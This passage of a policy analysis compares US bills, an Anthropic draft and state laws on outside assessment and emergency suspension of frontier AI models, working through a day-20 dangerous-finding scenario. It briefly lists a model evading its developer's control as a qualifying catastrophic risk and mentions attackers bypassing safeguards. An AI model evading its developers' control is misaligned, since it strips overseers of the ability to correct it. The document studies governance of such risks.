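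If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The secretary must consult the under secretary but can act without the agreement of either the under secretary or the assessor.

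The bill gives assessors mixed incentives. A developer chooses its own assessor and may prefer a lenient one, though the under secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest. But an assessor can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. It therefore has reason to write down every doubt. If all assessors do this, the secretary will find it harder to tell serious warnings from defensive ones.

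The emergency power would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have had to follow the bill's procedure to impose its export controls on Anthropic for that reason. The clause would not have applied if officials had given another reason, such as concern about espionage.

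The bill may change considerably. Politico reported in November, according to Lau and colleagues, that Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting, override only state laws that were less strict, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

### Drafts that rely on the courts

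*The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan from June, would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for three years, ten times what Congress had provided. CAISI would license private assessors to examine developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The assessors would report to CAISI and could refer violations to the U.S. attorney general, or to state attorneys general who wanted them.

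The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft lists fines of up to $1 million a day and court injunctions, but no emergency power to suspend a model. The draft would have given CAISI money, staff and secure legal status, but no power over a release. The FRONTIER Act added that power but gave it to the secretary, and it put the new under secretary, not CAISI, in charge of licensing assessors.

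Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Reuters described in October, citing Politico. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other agency or official could suspend it.

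The company has an interest in this last rule because two of its models were offline for most of June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* notes that a company subject to the law wrote the draft. But the FRONTIER Act sets similar limits on other officials, so the idea also appeals to legislators.

S. 2938, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would instead make release depend on cooperation with a new testing programme in the Energy Department. A developer could not release an advanced system unless it had met its duties to the programme, such as handing over detailed information about how it trained the system. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. A developer that cooperated fully could release a system that had done very badly in the tests, but the government would know the results.

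### State laws on outside review

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside assessors, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. It leaves them a good deal of choice about what the assessors do. ML Strategies, a lobbying and consulting firm, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits.

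An annual audit can show whether a company follows its own rules, but developers now release several models a year, so auditors could well examine a model months after its release. Their findings would then help most with the next model, if the developer used the same procedures for it.

The federal proposals could end some of these duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act lists the California and Illinois laws and New York's RAISE Act as examples of laws the Act is meant to override. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says a single national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules.

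### A dangerous finding on day 20

To compare the proposals, suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on day 40. On day 20, an assessor finds that the model could help an unskilled attacker shut down hospital networks. Under proposals that involve the NSA, the agency's review began on day 0.

| Proposal or law | Who hears about the finding | Who can stop the release | What must be shown | If nobody acts |
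|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | The regulator, during certification | The regulator | The developer must show that the model meets every requirement | The model stays unreleased |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, which made the finding | The NSA, through its recommendations, by day 30 or day 60 | MeriTalk reports no standard of proof | The developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, by day 23, if the risk is imminent and catastrophic | The secretary | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | The developer may release |
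| Great American AI Act | CAISI, through the assessor's report | A court, if an attorney general sues | A violation of the act | The developer may release |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours of a completed assessment | A federal judge, if the department asks | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the draft's thresholds | The developer may release |
| California's SB 53 | The public, through a summary at release | No official under this law | Not applicable | The developer may release |

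Only approval regulation keeps the model unreleased by default. Under the other arrangements, someone has to act before day 40 to stop the release, so a finding will have no effect if it goes to the wrong office or to an official who is too busy to act on it.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have ten days to turn its finding into recommendations, or 40 with an extension. A simple fix, such as blocking certain requests, might be ready by then. But testers would also need to check whether attackers could bypass it, which could take longer than finding the original problem. Near the deadline, the NSA might have to choose between recommending a barely tested fix and allowing the model's release.

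Under the FRONTIER Act, if the assessor makes its referral on day 23, the secretary can issue a provisional order the same day, without first hearing the developer if the risk is too urgent to wait. The order lasts at most 45 days, until day 68. The developer has until day 33 to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide, so the decision could come as late as day 63. Since a final order must follow the hearing and begin while the provisional one is still in force, the secretary might have only five days to issue it. If the secretary missed that deadline, the model could go on sale, and the secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary needs a new finding to renew it.

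The power to stop release depends on the assessor calling the risk imminent and catastrophic. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk must be close, but the harm may be further off. A model due for release in 20 days could plausibly qualify. The assessor would also have to believe that a single attack might seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. Some attacks on hospitals might do that much harm, but a model that made thousands of small thefts easier could fall outside the definition even if the thefts did more harm in total.

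The slower procedure would apply if the assessor decided that the risk was serious but not imminent. If the assessor had approved the developer's safeguards in an earlier report, it would have until day 27 to withdraw that approval in writing, and the developer would have until day 48 to respond to the under secretary. The developer could therefore release the model on day 40, before its response was due. The attorney general could seek an injunction if the release broke the developer's own published safety framework, which the bill makes binding. A developer that had promised not to release such a model could then be in a worse legal position than one that had promised very little, although the under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

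The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ most in when a judge becomes involved. Under the draft, the government must persuade a judge before it stops a release. Courts can issue temporary orders within days, but the department would need lawyers and technical witnesses ready at short notice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary acts first, and courts cannot review a provisional order until the final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds. At the earlier hearing, the secretary or an official the secretary chooses reviews the secretary's own decision, though the secretary must show "adequate evidence". A developer could lose six weeks of sales to a mistaken order. For a model whose weights anyone could download, a six-week delay might still do less harm than waiting for a judge, because nobody can recall the copies.

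### Constitutional limits on binding advice

Congress could try to avoid such delays by making an expert panel's finding binding. Two US Supreme Court rulings from 27 June 2025 suggest the limits of its power to do so.

*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* concerned the Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of volunteer medical experts. Most American health insurers must cover the services it recommends at no charge to patients. Several Texas employers and individuals objected to paying for insurance that covered HIV-prevention drugs, which the panel had recommended. They argued that the panel's members held too much power for people the president had not nominated. Under the Constitution, the president must nominate and the Senate must confirm principal officers, who answer to nobody below the president. Congress may let department heads appoint inferior officers.

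The Court upheld the panel by six votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that its members were inferior officers because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and could review and block their recommendations before they took effect. The panel's advice can therefore bind insurers but not the secretary. The next month the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., postponed one of the panel's meetings.

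Congress could give a panel the power to block an AI model but let the commerce secretary dismiss its members and reverse their findings. The panel would then probably survive a constitutional challenge, but its members would have reason to tell the secretary what he wanted to hear. If nobody could reverse their findings, each member would probably need Senate confirmation. The same would probably apply to an American copy of Australia's drug-subsidy committee, whose refusal the minister cannot override. The NSA's role in the American AI Security Act seems safer from such a challenge, because the agency's director already needs Senate confirmation and works under the defence secretary.

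In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the challengers argued that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had handed government power to a private company. The FCC charges telecommunications companies to subsidise phone and internet service for rural areas, schools and others. The private company, a non-profit, estimates how much money the programme will need each quarter, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the charge. Under the FCC's rules, the estimates take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, and a lower court had doubted that it really checked them.

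The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement too, again by six to three. Justice Kagan's opinion treated the company as an adviser because the commission could revise the company's figures and remained responsible for the charge. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Constitution requires an official to keep formal authority but seems to allow a private adviser considerable real authority.

The FRONTIER Act fits both rulings fairly well. Its private assessors can trigger a review, but only the secretary can stop a model. A law that banned release until a private assessor had signed a certificate would be at greater legal risk, especially if no official could overrule a refusal. Courts might still uphold it, since companies that sell shares to the public have long needed private auditors to examine their accounts. But the government oversees those auditors closely, and their standards are far more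 settled than tests for dangerous AI.

### Objections from several sides

*The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) makes a libertarian case against approval before release. Londoño expects companies to capture the regulator and politicians to use it against companies they dislike. He thinks the danger is greater for AI than for most products, because models produce text and images, so control over a model can become control over speech.

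This is a serious worry about the American AI Security Act, because the NSA works largely in secret and a developer might never see the full evidence against its model. It applies less to the FRONTIER Act, which requires a written finding, gives the developer the information behind the order and excludes publicly accessible information. Londoño would prefer rules set by Congress to the White House's informal system. But a clear power is also easier to use. In June, officials had to stretch export controls to stop a model, and some may have hesitated because of this.

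*AI Regulation in Development* (2026), by the law firm Haug Partners, suggests that a 30-day review may be too long for developers competing for customers and too short for adequate testing. A longer review would give testers more time but delay release further. Giving testers access before the model is finished, as *Certified Safe* proposes, might help more, though they would have to repeat some tests because the final model might behave differently.

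Business opinion is divided, but OpenAI has called for compulsory evaluation, and Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. Large developers may gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by requiring assessors only for very large developers. However, no licensed assessor would have to examine an equally dangerous model trained by a smaller company, although the secretary could suspend it.

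The Great American AI Act would stop states from regulating how companies develop models but let them regulate how people use them. According to Haug Partners, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects that a model can acquire unlawful behaviour, such as discrimination, during development, when states could no longer intervene. The draft's sponsors argue that a national market needs one set of rules. Their override of state law would expire after three years. The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws, only those on transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but its override has no end date. Trahan's reported change would let states set stricter rules, which would answer much of the ACLU's objection but bring back the differing state rules that Obernolte wants to avoid.

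Supporters of open government could also object to the FRONTIER Act's secrecy. The public would see redacted versions of assessors' reports, and the secretary would have to publish final orders. The bill does not require the secretary to publish provisional orders, which could keep a model off the market for 45 days without a public explanation. Congress would receive a copy within three days, so opponents of the administration could at least ask questions.

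Safety advocates are likely to object to the thresholds. Harm on the scale of fifty casualties or $1 billion in damage is hard to prove before anyone has used a model. The FRONTIER Act also lets the under secretary raise the limits on computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. This may be the wrong way round for computation, since training keeps getting more efficient. Raising the limit would spare developers of harmless models pointless paperwork, but Congress would have to pass a new law to cover dangerous models below it.

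The American version of ControlAI's plan to license AI training would create an independent agency outside the Commerce Department, led by Senate-confirmed commissioners from both parties. The agency would prohibit some capabilities, including the ability to improve other AI systems, whereas the reworked FRONTIER Act would only require disclosure and audits of such work.

A licence before training would avoid the rush on day 20, because the developer could not release the model until the agency was satisfied. But officials would have to judge a model that did not exist yet, using estimates of its capabilities. If those estimates were poor, the agency would have to refuse many harmless projects or approve some dangerous ones, and it would still need good tests of the finished model to find its mistakes.
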